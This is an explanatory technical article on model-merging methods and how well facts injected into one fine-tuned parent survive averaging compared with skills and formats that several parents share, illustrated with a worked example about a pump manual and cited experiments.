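# Whether model merging preserves injected factual knowledge as well as skills and style

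## What merging does to a model's weights, and how the survival of a fact is measured

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The networks are usually copies of one language model that different teams have trained further for different purposes. Merging requires no further training and no access to the training data, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the copies. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its commercial language model, describes a large example. The company trained six specialist models (code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, long documents, and answering from retrieved text) and merged their weights at two points in the model's training.

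Those specialists differ in their abilities and habits. None was made to hold a particular body of new facts, and it is less obvious that merging works for facts. Suppose a pump company trains one copy of a language model on its product manual, until the copy can answer that the relief valve on a certain pump opens at 6 bar. It trains a second copy to answer every question in a fixed format, a single sentence followed by a part number. An engineer then averages the two sets of weights. Does the averaged model still answer 6 bar and keep to the format?

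If the format survives and the valve pressure doesn't, the pressure may have been lost because it is a fact, because it was new to the original model, or because only one of the two copies had learned it. The original model had never seen the manual, but it had met thousands of answer formats. Only one copy had learned the format in this example too, but in practice specialists often share skills. Cohere, for instance, deliberately included a small amount of data from the other domains in each specialist's training. Most experiments change more than one of these three factors at a time.

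### Base models, deltas and adapters

The common starting point of all the copies is the base model; call its weights $\theta_0$. Fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples, and each fine-tuned copy that goes into a merge is a parent model, with weights $\theta_i$. What a parent has learned since the split is, in the weights, a list of differences:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$$

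This is the parent's delta, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) named a task vector in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Adding the delta back to the base model gives exactly the parent, so the valve pressure must be somewhere in those differences, though probably spread over many of them. The delta points roughly in the direction that improves the model on that parent's training data. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), makes this precise by showing that under standard assumptions a delta approximates a gradient.

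Knowledge injection is any training meant to put particular new facts into a model's weights. One method is continual pretraining, in which a finished base model is trained further to predict the next token in a large body of text, often from one domain such as medicine or law. Another is fine-tuning on questions and answers about a document.

Many of the parents in this field are LoRA adapters. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix is simple enough to write as a product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, training leaves $W_0$ alone and learns only

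$$\Delta W = BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. (A fixed constant also multiplies the product; the formulas below leave it out.) For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a full delta has about 16.8 million entries and a rank-8 adapter has 65,536. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. That makes it practical to keep one adapter per document. Whether it makes sense is another matter: Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, point out that people designed and mostly use LoRA for adapting a model to a task, and that an adapter good for this need not be a reliable store of exact facts.

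All of this requires the parents to share a base model. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights without changing what it computes, so there is no reason to expect weights in the same position to do the same job in two networks trained from scratch. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, that fine-tuned copies of one model keep its ordering and stay close enough together that the points between them usually also work. The survey gives a bound for two parents: the loss of their average is at most the average of their losses, plus a term that grows with the square of the distance between them. This bound guarantees less for a fact that only one parent learned. The second copy never saw the manual, so its loss on questions about the manual is about as high as the base model's. Even with the distance term at zero, the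 bound guarantees only that the merged model's loss on those questions is no higher than halfway between the two parents' losses.

### The merge operators

**Plain averaging** is the default, because it has nothing to tune. With $n$ parents,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i$$

The second form is useful here because it shows that averaging the models is the same as adding up their deltas and dividing by the number of models. A weighted average replaces $1/n$ with weights that sum to 1, so a larger weight for one parent leaves less for the others. Cohere used a weighted average, chose the weights by manual search, and reports no significant improvement from more complex methods.

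**Task arithmetic** drops the requirement that the weights sum to 1, so that each delta can enter at whatever strength works best:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\tau_i$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is a merge coefficient. Ilharco and colleagues used a single $\lambda$ for all the deltas in a merge and chose it by testing on held-out examples. At $\lambda = 1/n$ the formula gives the plain average again, and at $\lambda = 1$ it adds every delta without scaling it.

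**Spherical interpolation**, or SLERP, aims to stop the merged weights from shrinking. A straight line between two vectors of equal length passes closer to the origin than either end does; SLERP follows the arc instead:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{\sin\varphi}\Big(\theta_1\sin\big[(1-t)\varphi\big] + \theta_2\sin\big[t\varphi\big]\Big)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the angle between the two vectors, and $t$ is the position along the arc, from 0 to 1. The method merges only two parents at a time, and Song and Zheng note that people mostly apply it layer by layer. The weight vectors of two lightly fine-tuned copies of one base model are almost parallel, so the formula reduces to nearly a plain weighted average. For two deltas at right angles, however, the halfway point keeps about 0.71 of each, while averaging keeps 0.5.

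**TIES** tries to reduce interference, the loss that occurs because other deltas change the same computation. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, do it in three steps:

1. Trim: in each delta, keep the largest entries by absolute size (the top 20% in their standard recipe) and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the surviving entries across parents and take the sign of the total.
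3. Merge: average only the entries that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros. Multiply the result by $\lambda$ and add it to the base model.

Suppose three parents have the entries +6, −2 and −2 for some weight after trimming. Plain averaging gives about +0.7. TIES discards the two negative entries because the total, +2, is positive, so the merged entry is +6. A large change that only one parent made can therefore survive at full size. A small change can be lost, either because it is trimmed or because its sign is opposite to the total's, and the entries behind a particular fact may be small.

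**DARE** thins the deltas out so that they collide less. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each entry to zero with probability $p$ and enlarge the survivors to compensate:

$$\hat{\tau}_i = \frac{m_i \odot \tau_i}{1-p}$$

where $m_i$ is a random list of zeros and ones, with ones at a rate of $1-p$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. At $p = 0.9$ one entry in ten survives, at ten times its size. Some other operator, such as task arithmetic, then does the actual merging. The rescaling keeps the output of each linear layer the same on average over the random draws. It doesn't keep it the same in any one draw: at $p = 0.9$ the random error in each entry has a standard deviation of three times the entry itself. With tiny deltas that is apparently harmless, presumably because the errors are small and largely cancel. Yu and colleagues report that ordinary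 fine-tuning usually moves weights by less than 0.002, but that continual pretraining can move them by around 0.03, and there DARE stops working. That is awkward for anyone who wants to merge knowledge, since continual pretraining is one of the main ways of injecting it.

**Concatenation** applies to LoRA adapters, and its purpose is to combine them without squeezing them into the original rank. It places the $B$ matrices side by side and stacks the $A$ matrices on top of one another:

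$$\begin{bmatrix} B_1 & \cdots & B_n \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} A_1 \\ \vdots \\ A_n \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} B_iA_i$$

The right-hand side is the plain sum of the deltas, so unscaled concatenation is the same as task arithmetic with every coefficient at 1, and its update is $n$ times as large as that of averaging. Multiplying each $B_i$ by $1/n$ first turns concatenation into exact averaging. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), a paper on image models, uses the weighted form of this method and found that the result matched the weighted sum of the parents to within about $4 \times 10^{-9}$. If a paper compares concatenation with averaging without rescaling, the comparison partly reflects the difference in update size. With or without rescaling, concatenation turns $n$ adapters of rank $r$ into one larger adapter of rank $nr$. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which studies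 adapters that each hold one document, rejects concatenation for streams of documents because both the memory and the strength of the update keep growing.

There is also a tempting shortcut that does something else entirely: averaging the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) writes out what happens with two adapters. At equal weights, the product is

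$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\right)$$

Each parent's own delta has a weight of one quarter instead of the one half it would have in a true average. The last two terms combine one adapter's output side with the other's input side, which neither parent learned to do, so a fact that disappears in this kind of merge is weak evidence about averaging.

### Facts, skills and dispositions

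Here, a fact is a single item that the rest of the training data doesn't imply. If the line about the relief valve were deleted from the manual, "6 bar" couldn't be worked out from the other lines. Back and colleagues built an almost pure example, a phone book of fictional names and numbers in which every entry is independent of the others.

A skill is an ability that applies to many inputs, such as solving equations or writing code. The deletion test gives the opposite result for skills than for facts, because a model that has practised on a thousand equations loses very little if one of them is removed. A disposition is a general way of responding, such as a format, a tone or a readiness to refuse. As with a skill, every training example teaches the same thing, but the base model can usually already do what the disposition requires and only has to start doing it by default.

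Many things worth testing combine facts, skills and dispositions. A medical exam question might describe a patient and ask which of four drugs to give. Answering it takes a fact (this drug is dangerous in kidney failure), a skill (working out from the blood results that the kidneys are failing) and a disposition (replying with a letter rather than a paragraph of advice). If a merged model scores worse on such questions, the score alone doesn't show which of these it has lost. Even tests about a single document mix them. The benchmark that Back and colleagues made from 15 recent research papers ranges from recall of key information to inferences about a paper's logical structure. The distinction between facts, skills and dispositions is still useful, but it is easier to apply to training data than to exam scores.

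### Retention

The natural measure of survival is the share of the parent's gain over the base model that the merged model keeps:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{S_{\text{merged}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{parent}} - S_{\text{base}}}$$

where $S$ is the score on some test. To go back to the pumps, with invented numbers: the base model gets 20% of the questions about the manual right, because some answers are standard across the industry. The parent that studied the manual gets 90%, and the merged model 48%. Retention is 28/70, or 40%. On the format, the base model complies 5% of the time, the other parent 95% and the merged model 86%, so retention is 81/90, or 90%.

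Much of the literature instead reports normalized accuracy, which is the merged model's accuracy divided by the fine-tuned model's. Ilharco and colleagues use this measure, and *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) still does. It is meant to put easy and hard tasks on one scale, but it also counts whatever the base model could already do. For the manual, normalized accuracy would be 53%. The gap between normalized accuracy and retention can be much larger. On the eight image tasks that Ilharco and colleagues used, their largest base model averaged 64.8% before fine-tuning and 94.0% after it, so a merge that accomplished nothing would have a normalized accuracy of about 69% and a retention of zero. For invented facts the two measures nearly agree, because the base score is close to zero. Comparing normalized accuracy across skills and facts therefore makes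 skills seem to survive merging better than they do.

Retention is unreliable when the parent gained little, because the denominator is small and the ratio is mostly noise. If the base model scores 50%, the parent 52% and the merged model 51%, retention is 50%, but that figure may rest on a single question in a hundred. Retention can also fall below zero or exceed 100%, which is fine as long as nobody clips the values.

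### How a retention figure can mislead

Guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options scores 25% on average. Subtracting the base model's score removes this floor only if the base model is guessing. Suppose it replies in paragraphs that the scoring program can't read, and so scores 5%, while the parent scores 85%. Now suppose the parent is merged with a copy that has learned to answer with a single letter, and the merge destroys every fact. The merged model will pick letters at random and score 25%, so its apparent retention will be (25 − 5)/(85 − 5), or 25%, even though it has kept none of the facts. Making sure that all three models answer in a readable form before comparing them avoids this error, for instance by comparing the probabilities they give to the four letters. The usual correction for guessing is then unnecessary, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of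 retention by the same factor.

Facts the base model already knew can distort the retention score in a subtler way. For example, a test might have 100 questions, 60 on facts the base model knew and 40 on facts found only in the manual. The parent learns all 40 new facts but forgets 10 old ones, so it scores 90. The merged model recovers all 60 old facts but keeps only 15 new ones, so it scores 75. Measured as gains over the base model's score of 60, retention is 15/30, or 50%, although only 37.5% of the new facts survived. This kind of recovery does happen. Cohere describes merging a specialist with the model it came from to restore abilities that the specialist's training had damaged.

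One remedy is to keep only the questions that the base model fails, ideally over several attempts, since it may fail once by chance. A better one is to use facts that the model cannot know, such as the entries in the fictional phone book. It is also unlikely to know facts from papers published after its training data was collected. Back and colleagues also use counterfactual statements, such as one placing Paris in Italy. These are certainly new to the model, but they test something harder than adding a fact, because the old answer is still in the base weights and merging with other parents may pull the model back towards it.

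How well a fact seems to survive also depends on the scoring rule. Back and colleagues count a phone number as right only if it matches exactly, so one wrong digit scores the same as no answer. Yang and colleagues give partial credit based on how many words an answer shares with the correct one. A slightly damaged memory can therefore look like a total loss under exact matching but a mild one under word overlap. Comparing exact recall of facts with, say, a judge's rating of tone introduces a difference that merging didn't cause.

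Measured recall also depends on how a question is worded. If the manual contains the sentence "The relief valve opens at 6 bar", a model may be able to finish the sentence but fail when a customer asks how much pressure the pump can take before it vents. It may also fail when asked the reverse question, which component opens at 6 bar. A test that uses only the original wording would miss both failures. Recall of the training text and recall under new wording therefore need separate scores, each divided by the parent's score on the same test. Otherwise, the merge could appear to have lost an ability that the parent never had.

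Average retention doesn't show which facts survived a merge or how reliably the merged model recalls each one. If retention is 50% on a hundred new facts, the model could always get the same fifty right and the other fifty wrong, or it could get each fact right about half the time. In the second case, a larger merge coefficient or several attempts per question might recover the facts. In the first case, these might not help, and someone using the model to service a pump would want to know which fifty facts it gets right. To distinguish the two cases, an evaluation has to record whether the parent and the merged model answer each fact correctly, over repeated attempts and more than one wording. It also helps to record the probability that the merged model gives to the correct answer, because this can fall a long way before the answer changes.

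## Why averaging keeps what the parents share and weakens what only one has learned

Averaging doesn't treat everything in a parent model alike. To see why, write each delta as a shared part $s$, which all the deltas contain, plus a private part $p_i$:

$$\tau_i = s + p_i$$

The average of $n$ deltas is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i = s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

Averaging keeps the shared part at full size, because adding $n$ copies and dividing by $n$ gives back one copy. It shrinks each private part to $1/n$ of its size. This loss is dilution, and it occurs even if the other deltas are irrelevant to the question. If every specialist at the pump company has learned to reply in short sentences, that habit is in $s$ and keeps its full strength. The relief valve's pressure is in only one parent's $p_i$, so a merge of four models contains it at a quarter of its strength.

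This algebra is exact, but it only describes weights. A quarter-strength delta doesn't have to mean a quarter of the right answers.

### A worked example

Before a language model picks its next word, it gives every candidate a score, and each point of lead multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Call the right answer's score minus its strongest rival's score the margin, $m$. The model's preferred answer is right when $m$ is above zero. If the weights move only a little, the margin changes roughly in proportion:

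$$m(\theta_0 + \tau) \approx m(\theta_0) + \tau \cdot \nabla m(\theta_0)$$

The last term is the delta's lift. Under this linear approximation, half the delta gives half the lift.

The numbers in this example are invented. In the base model, 6 bar trails 8 bar by 2 points, and the delta of the parent trained on the manual adds 5 points in favour of 6 bar. For a second fact in the manual, the right answer trails by only 0.5 in the base model, and the same delta again adds 5. The answer format also trails by 2 in the base model, but every parent's delta adds 5 to it. We assume for now that no other delta affects the two facts.

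| Parents in the merge | Valve pressure (trails by 2) | Nearly known fact (trails by 0.5) | Format every parent learned (trails by 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.00 | +4.50 | +3.00 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +2.00 | +3.00 |
| 3 | −0.33 | +1.17 | +3.00 |
| 9 | −1.44 | +0.06 | +3.00 |
| 10 | −1.50 | 0.00 | +3.00 |

The valve pressure survives a merge of two parents but not three, while the nearly known fact survives a merge of nine. The format keeps its full lift regardless of the number of parents.

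The valve pressure is lost gradually, though the loss can look sudden. If 6 and 8 are the only serious candidates, the probability of the correct answer, 6, falls from 95% in the parent to 62% in a merge of two models and 42% in a merge of three. A model that always gives its most likely answer is therefore always right after a merge of two and always wrong after a merge of three, but if it samples its answers, it is still right about two times in five after a merge of three.

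The example generalises easily. If the right answer trails by $d$ in the base model, and $k$ of the $n$ parents have each learned a lift of $g$, the merged margin is $-d + (k/n)g$. The answer survives when

$$\frac{k}{n} > \frac{d}{g}$$

Here $d$ measures how new the item is to the base model, and $k/n$ measures how widely the parents share it. The formula has no term for whether the item is a fact. Under this formula, facts could still fare worse than skills on average, but only because an injected fact is usually both new and known to only one parent.

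The table somewhat overstates how well the nearly known fact survives merging. Training raises an answer's margin more slowly as that margin grows, so a fact that started close to being the top answer probably gets a smaller lift. If training instead leaves both facts with a margin of +3, the nearly known one gets a lift of 3.5 and survives a merge of six models, still far more than the other fact's two.

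In the linear approximation, averaging also preserves a format that the parents learned through different weights. If each of five deltas raises the format score by 5 points, their average raises it by 5 too.

### Summing instead of averaging

An obvious remedy for dilution is to add the deltas at full strength, which is task arithmetic with every merge coefficient at 1. The valve pressure then gets its whole lift of 5. But so does everything else the other deltas do to that question. If delta $j$ changes the valve margin by $c_j$, the merged margin is

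$$-2 + 5 + \sum_{j} c_j$$

If nine other parents each take 0.4 off, the total is −0.6 and the fact is lost again, this time to interference. If the side effects have random signs, they mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 1.2, so the fact usually survives. Summing therefore works well for private facts when side effects are small or unrelated, but badly when they point the same way.

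Summing also has a cost for what the parents share. Ten parents that each learned the format now apply it ten times over, a lift of 50 where 5 was intended. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Knowledge Hurts*, study this over-counting. They split the summed delta for a layer into separate directions and ask, for each direction and each parent, how much larger the merged response is than the parent's own. If $a_i$ is parent $i$'s response along a direction, the factor is

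$$1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{a_j \cdot a_i}{\lVert a_i \rVert^2}$$

A direction has a factor of 1 if only one parent uses it and a factor of 10 if ten parents use it identically. In a merge of eight image classifiers, the overlaps were mostly positive and concentrated in the few strongest directions.

The correction shrinks each over-counted direction and needs no data or training. On the smallest image model, with eight tasks, it raised the average accuracy of task arithmetic from 68.9% to 81.9%. The base model scored 48.0% and the separate parents 90.5%, so retention of the parents' gain over the base model rose from about 49% to 80%. With fourteen tasks, uncorrected task arithmetic scored 46.4%, below the base model's 56.6%, while the corrected version reached 63.1%. The experiment shows that over-counting lowers accuracy in ordinary merges, but it tested only skills, so it doesn't show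 what the correction would do for planted facts.

A single coefficient therefore can't suit both kinds of content. In the worked example with ten parents, a coefficient of 0.1 gives the format the right strength but loses the valve pressure. A coefficient of 0.5 keeps the valve pressure, at +0.5, but applies the format at five times the right strength. Someone who tunes the coefficient on a benchmark of general skills also determines, probably without noticing, how many facts that only one parent has learned are kept.

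### When deltas leave one another alone

Summing would be safe if each delta changed the model's behaviour only on its own subject. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, turned this into a formal condition, which they call weight disentanglement. Let $D_i$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $i$, with no overlap between tasks. For coefficients in the relevant range, the model $f$ must satisfy

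$$f\Big(x;\, \theta_0 + \sum_{j}\lambda_j\tau_j\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\, \theta_0 + \lambda_i\tau_i) & \text{if } x \in D_i \\ f(x;\, \theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ is in none of the sets} \end{cases}$$

The merged model answers questions about the pump manual as if only the manual's delta had been added to the base model, and it answers unrelated questions as the base model would.

This condition rules out interference but not dilution. A merge can meet it perfectly and still lose the valve pressure, because $f(x; \theta_0 + \tau_i/3)$ may give the wrong answer by itself. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note more generally that a disentangled model may still perform badly at some values of the coefficient.

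They measured how far real models depart from the condition by counting how often adding a second delta changes the predictions on the first delta's inputs, and vice versa. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, these changes were rare close to the base weights and became common once both coefficients went above 1. The property seems to come from pretraining. When they fine-tuned randomly initialised networks, the smallest averaged 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but adding the deltas together gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network.

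Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, show what the condition becomes under the linear approximation. For every input $x$ that belongs to task $i$, and every other task $j$,

$$\tau_j \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x;\, \theta_0) = 0$$

which says that the side effects $c_j$ are all zero. A sufficient condition is that the tasks use separate internal features, as recognising cars and reading handwritten digits might. If both tasks rely on some feature, training on either one changes its weights, and the product is unlikely to be zero. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) cites a related result for linear models, in which interference between tasks vanishes on average when the tasks are orthogonal or nearly so.

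It isn't clear how well this carries over to facts. The image tasks in these experiments, such as satellite photographs, street numbers and car models, have little in common, whereas two manuals from the same pump company share vocabulary, layout and most of their questions. Researchers have also measured near-right angles between whole deltas for document adapters, but that doesn't answer the question, because the condition concerns the angle between one delta and the gradient on the other parent's questions. Two deltas can be orthogonal while one of them still shifts a particular answer.

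### Facts as entries in an associative memory

Research on how transformers, the networks behind language models, store facts gives a more concrete picture of interference. Transformers contain attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word position separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that each unit in a feed-forward layer pairs a key, which detects a pattern in the text, with a value, which makes certain next words more likely.

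*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) uses a slightly different version, in which a whole weight matrix acts as the memory. The key is a vector $k$ that represents the subject, such as the relief valve on a certain pump, and the value is a vector $v$ that leads the model to the answer. Adding the matrix $vk^\top$ to the weights stores the pair. If $k$ has length 1, multiplying that matrix by $k$ returns $v$. The paper's editing method inserts a fact with one such update, adjusted to disturb what the matrix already stores as little as possible.

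Suppose $n$ parents each store one such pair in the same matrix. When the averaged model looks up the first key, the update returns

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(v_1 + \sum_{j \neq 1}(k_j \cdot k_1)\,v_j\Big)$$

Suppose one parent has learned the valve pressure for pump A and another has learned the one for pump B, and the two facts' keys overlap by 0.6 because both describe relief valves. After averaging, a question about pump A retrieves 0.5 of A's value and 0.3 of B's. Summing the deltas instead retrieves 1.0 of A's and 0.6 of B's, which is the same ratio. Averaging therefore weakens a new fact relative to the base model's original answer, but not relative to the other parents' facts.

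The merged model's wrong answers can therefore help distinguish dilution from interference. If the model repeats the base model's guess of 8 bar, the likely cause is dilution, and a larger coefficient may help. If it gives pump B's pressure for pump A, the cause is interference, and a larger coefficient will probably just make it more confident in the wrong answer.

Facts of the same kind are likely to overlap. *Position* (2025), a paper on reusing LoRA adapters, models an adapter that has learned several facts as roughly a sum of such updates, with cross-terms because the facts share a relation. It also predicts that adding two adapters won't chain their facts together. If one adapter had learned that the pump in building 3 is model A and another had learned model A's valve pressure, a model with both still couldn't output the pressure at which the pump in building 3 vents. *Muon Learns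 Facts Better* (2026) describes earlier theoretical work in which correlated embeddings affect the interference between stored associations.

Storage space is unlikely to be the problem in a small merge. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) cites a result that a $d \times d$ matrix can recall $N$ pairs with random keys as long as $d^2$ is much larger than $N(\log N)^4$. Apart from the logarithms, capacity grows with the number of entries in the matrix, and a large model's matrices have millions of them.

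A single association can also be very local. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports an experiment that linked two randomly chosen common tokens by rewriting one feed-forward unit that the model hardly used. Wherever the first token appeared, the second rose from 578th to 1st among the model's predictions. Elsewhere its rank barely moved, from 778th to 782nd, and loss on other text rose by a quarter of one percent. Ordinary fine-tuning is much less local, since nothing steers it towards unused units. The same paper cites evidence that where researchers trace a fact barely predicts where editing it works. The key-value picture therefore describes well what a weight matrix can do, but is less reliable about where training stores a fact such as the valve pressure.

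### Where the linear picture may fail

The worked example assumes that a third of a delta gives a third of the lift. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested a strong form of this assumption by applying ordinary fine-tuned deltas to a strictly linear version of CLIP. On the eight-task merge, the smallest model's accuracy dropped from 71.4% to 57.1%. Fine-tuning evidently relies on effects that the first-order formula leaves out.

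A weaker kind of linearity, in which an averaged model's internal features match the average of its parents' features, holds up better. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two layer by layer in image models and the text model T5, and found them nearly equal in direction and length. The match improved with more pretraining and with tasks closer to the pretraining data. *SyMerge* (2024) found the same high similarity on seven pairs of image tasks, even at the midpoint between the parents.

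This is encouraging for the decomposition but a coarse test for facts. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 can still differ by 14% of their length, and learning a single valve pressure might well change the features by less than that. The parents' answers also may not average neatly even when their features do. Zhou and colleagues point out that models fine-tuned on different tasks needn't have a path of constant loss between them.

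Dilution could be worse than $1/n$ when a fact depends on changes in more than one layer. Perhaps recalling the valve pressure needs one layer to recognise the pump and a later layer to produce the answer, and training changed both. If each change is useless without the other, the effect depends on their product, so averaging two models halves both changes and keeps only a quarter of the effect.

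The size of an update is also an imperfect guide. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Conflict*, trained Qwen3 language models on one task after another and compared several predictors of forgetting. Update size had a rank correlation of 0.48 with forgetting. A measure of how well the directions of the new updates fitted the model's current state had a correlation of 0.59 overall and 0.86 in the largest model. Sequential training differs from a one-off merge, but these results are a reason not to expect the number of parents to explain everything.

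### Shortcuts and memorised text

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) tested the contrast between shared and private learning directly. They fine-tuned copies of BERT, a small, early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted an artificial shortcut in each copy's training data. They added new marker tokens to some reviews and labelled those reviews by a rule about the markers, regardless of what the text said. One rule based the label on the order of two markers. In another, a marker counted only if a third, "context" marker was also present. Training continued until each copy followed its rule on more than 95% of test examples.

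When they averaged two copies with different shortcuts, the model could still classify ordinary reviews, but both shortcuts were gone by the midpoint. With six copies, one per shortcut, accuracy on every shortcut fell to around chance, while accuracy on ordinary reviews rose slightly above that of the individual copies. They then trained two copies that shared one shortcut and each had another of its own. The shared shortcut survived averaging with a small drop, while the unshared ones faded.

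A single model trained on all the data together kept most of the shortcuts, so lack of room doesn't explain why merging loses them. Zaman and colleagues suggest that different copies store shared knowledge in the same weights and private knowledge in different ones. On a scale where 1 means identical use of the weights, they measured an overlap of about 0.8 for the task and 0.7 for the shortcuts. This difference is modest, and using separate weights should also protect a shortcut from interference, so dilution looks like the better explanation for its disappearance.

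In a separate experiment that comes closer to injected facts, the same researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on news text until they had partly memorised it. Each copy's training set had 3,000 passages, 1,000 of which were common to all the copies. The researchers measured memorisation by dividing how improbable a passage is under the fine-tuned model by how improbable it is under the base model, so a ratio of 1 means no memorisation and lower means more. The logarithm of this ratio is roughly the reduction in loss, so it also gives a retention figure to compare with the $1/n$ expected from pure dilution.

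| Copies merged | Ratio, private text | Loss reduction kept | Dilution alone ($1/n$) | Ratio, shared text | Loss reduction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 47% | 50% | 0.23 | 96% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 28% | 33% | 0.24 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 18% | 25% | 0.24 | 94% |

Retention on the private text is close to the dilution prediction but slightly below it. The other copies probably account for the shortfall, since each was worse than the base model on text it hadn't seen, with ratios of about 1.5. Both columns cover news passages that are equally factual, yet after a merge of three, the model kept 94% of the gain on the shared text and 28% on the private text. A single GPT-2 trained on all three sets together reached a ratio of 0.32 on each, so it had room for far more than the merged model retained.

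More training did not help facts survive the merge, although the worked example implies that a stronger lift should. After 5 passes through the training text, the individual copies had a ratio of 0.39 on their own passages, and a merge of three had 0.68. After 20 passes, the copies had memorised much more, with a ratio of 0.10, but the merge had 0.70. The side effects also grew, with the ratio on other copies' private text rising from about 1.0 to 3.3. Training harder on the manual may therefore do little to preserve the valve pressure if every other parent is also trained harder.

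The ratio can't show, however, whether the merged GPT-2 could still answer a question about any particular name or number in the text.

### Parallel and sequential training

Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, ran a similar test on images. They started with a small network that classified everyday photographs into 100 categories with 61.3% accuracy, then fine-tuned it on the same photographs after adding a small corner patch to half of them. In one version, the patch's colour indicated the category. In another, a patch of black-and-white noise in the opposite corner did. A model that has learned the colour cue correctly classifies about 98.6% of colour-marked photographs.

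They also varied how the parents came about. In the parallel set-up, both parents started from the base model. In the sequential set-up, training on the second cue started from the model that had learned the first, and they averaged the two stages. These are the results at the midpoint:

| Test | Parallel | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Colour cue, known to one parent | 65.0% | 79.7% |
| Colour cue, known to both parents | 96.7% | 98.9% |
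| Photographs without a cue | 60.9% | 62.4% |

A model that had learned only the noise cue scored 59.4% on the colour-marked photographs. Measured from that baseline, the parallel merge kept about 14% of the accuracy the colour cue had added, much less than half. This is consistent with dilution, because the cue raises accuracy only on photographs where it outweighs the rest of the picture, and a half-strength cue often doesn't. Accuracy rose sharply as the weights moved from the midpoint towards the colour-trained parent, reaching 79% with seven-tenths of the weight on that parent and 90% with four-fifths.

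The shared cue dipped slightly in the parallel merge, which fits the caveat about linearity. Both parents learned the cue starting from the same base model, but two training runs can reach slightly different solutions, and averaging them can weaken the cue a little.

Sequential training kept roughly half of the private cue's gain, measured against the same floor. A natural explanation is that the second parent inherited the first one's weights, so some of the colour cue was in both deltas. The cue can't have had much effect on the second parent's behaviour, though, since that parent scored only 65.0% on colour-marked photographs by the end of its training. Hess and colleagues found the same general pattern when the base model had seen only a third of the photographs. For the pump company, this suggests training the format on top of the copy already trained on the manual and then averaging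 the two stages, although a visual cue in a small image network is very different from a valve pressure in a language model.

### Is it being a fact that matters?

In these experiments, whether the parents shared something mattered more than whether it was factual. The merges lost rules such as "If this marker comes first, answer negative", which applies to any number of reviews. Every training example with the markers reinforced that rule, and by the deletion test it is closer to a skill or a disposition than to a fact like the relief valve's pressure. It still disappeared when only one parent had it, while shared news text, which is full of particular facts, came through almost intact.

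Newness alone doesn't explain the losses either. The marker tokens and coloured patches were new to the base models, yet the shortcuts and cues that both parents had learned survived. But the planted rules were very unfamiliar and often had to override a sensible answer the model already had, so $d$ in the worked example was large. None of these experiments tested a fact or skill that only one parent had learned but that the base model already nearly had. Under the linear picture, either should survive much larger merges.

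## How well skills, formats and styles survive merging

Most reports of successful merging concern skills and dispositions. Some of these survive almost intact, particularly when several parents share them or the base model could nearly do them already. But merging can erase much of the gain in a skill that only one parent has learned, and in at least one case, adding the deltas for three skills to a model left it worse at one of them than before.

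### Adding one behaviour to a finished model

The simplest case involves a single delta. In their original work on task arithmetic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting delta from the original model, which then wrote toxic text much less often and predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Huang and colleagues (2024) transferred instruction-following in a similar way, using what they called a chat vector. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its chat version and added the difference to a copy of the base model that had been further trained in another language. Merges of specialist-domain models with chat models use the same method. A disposition can evidently work on top of weights other than the ones it was learned on, at least when its delta is not diluted or combined with others.

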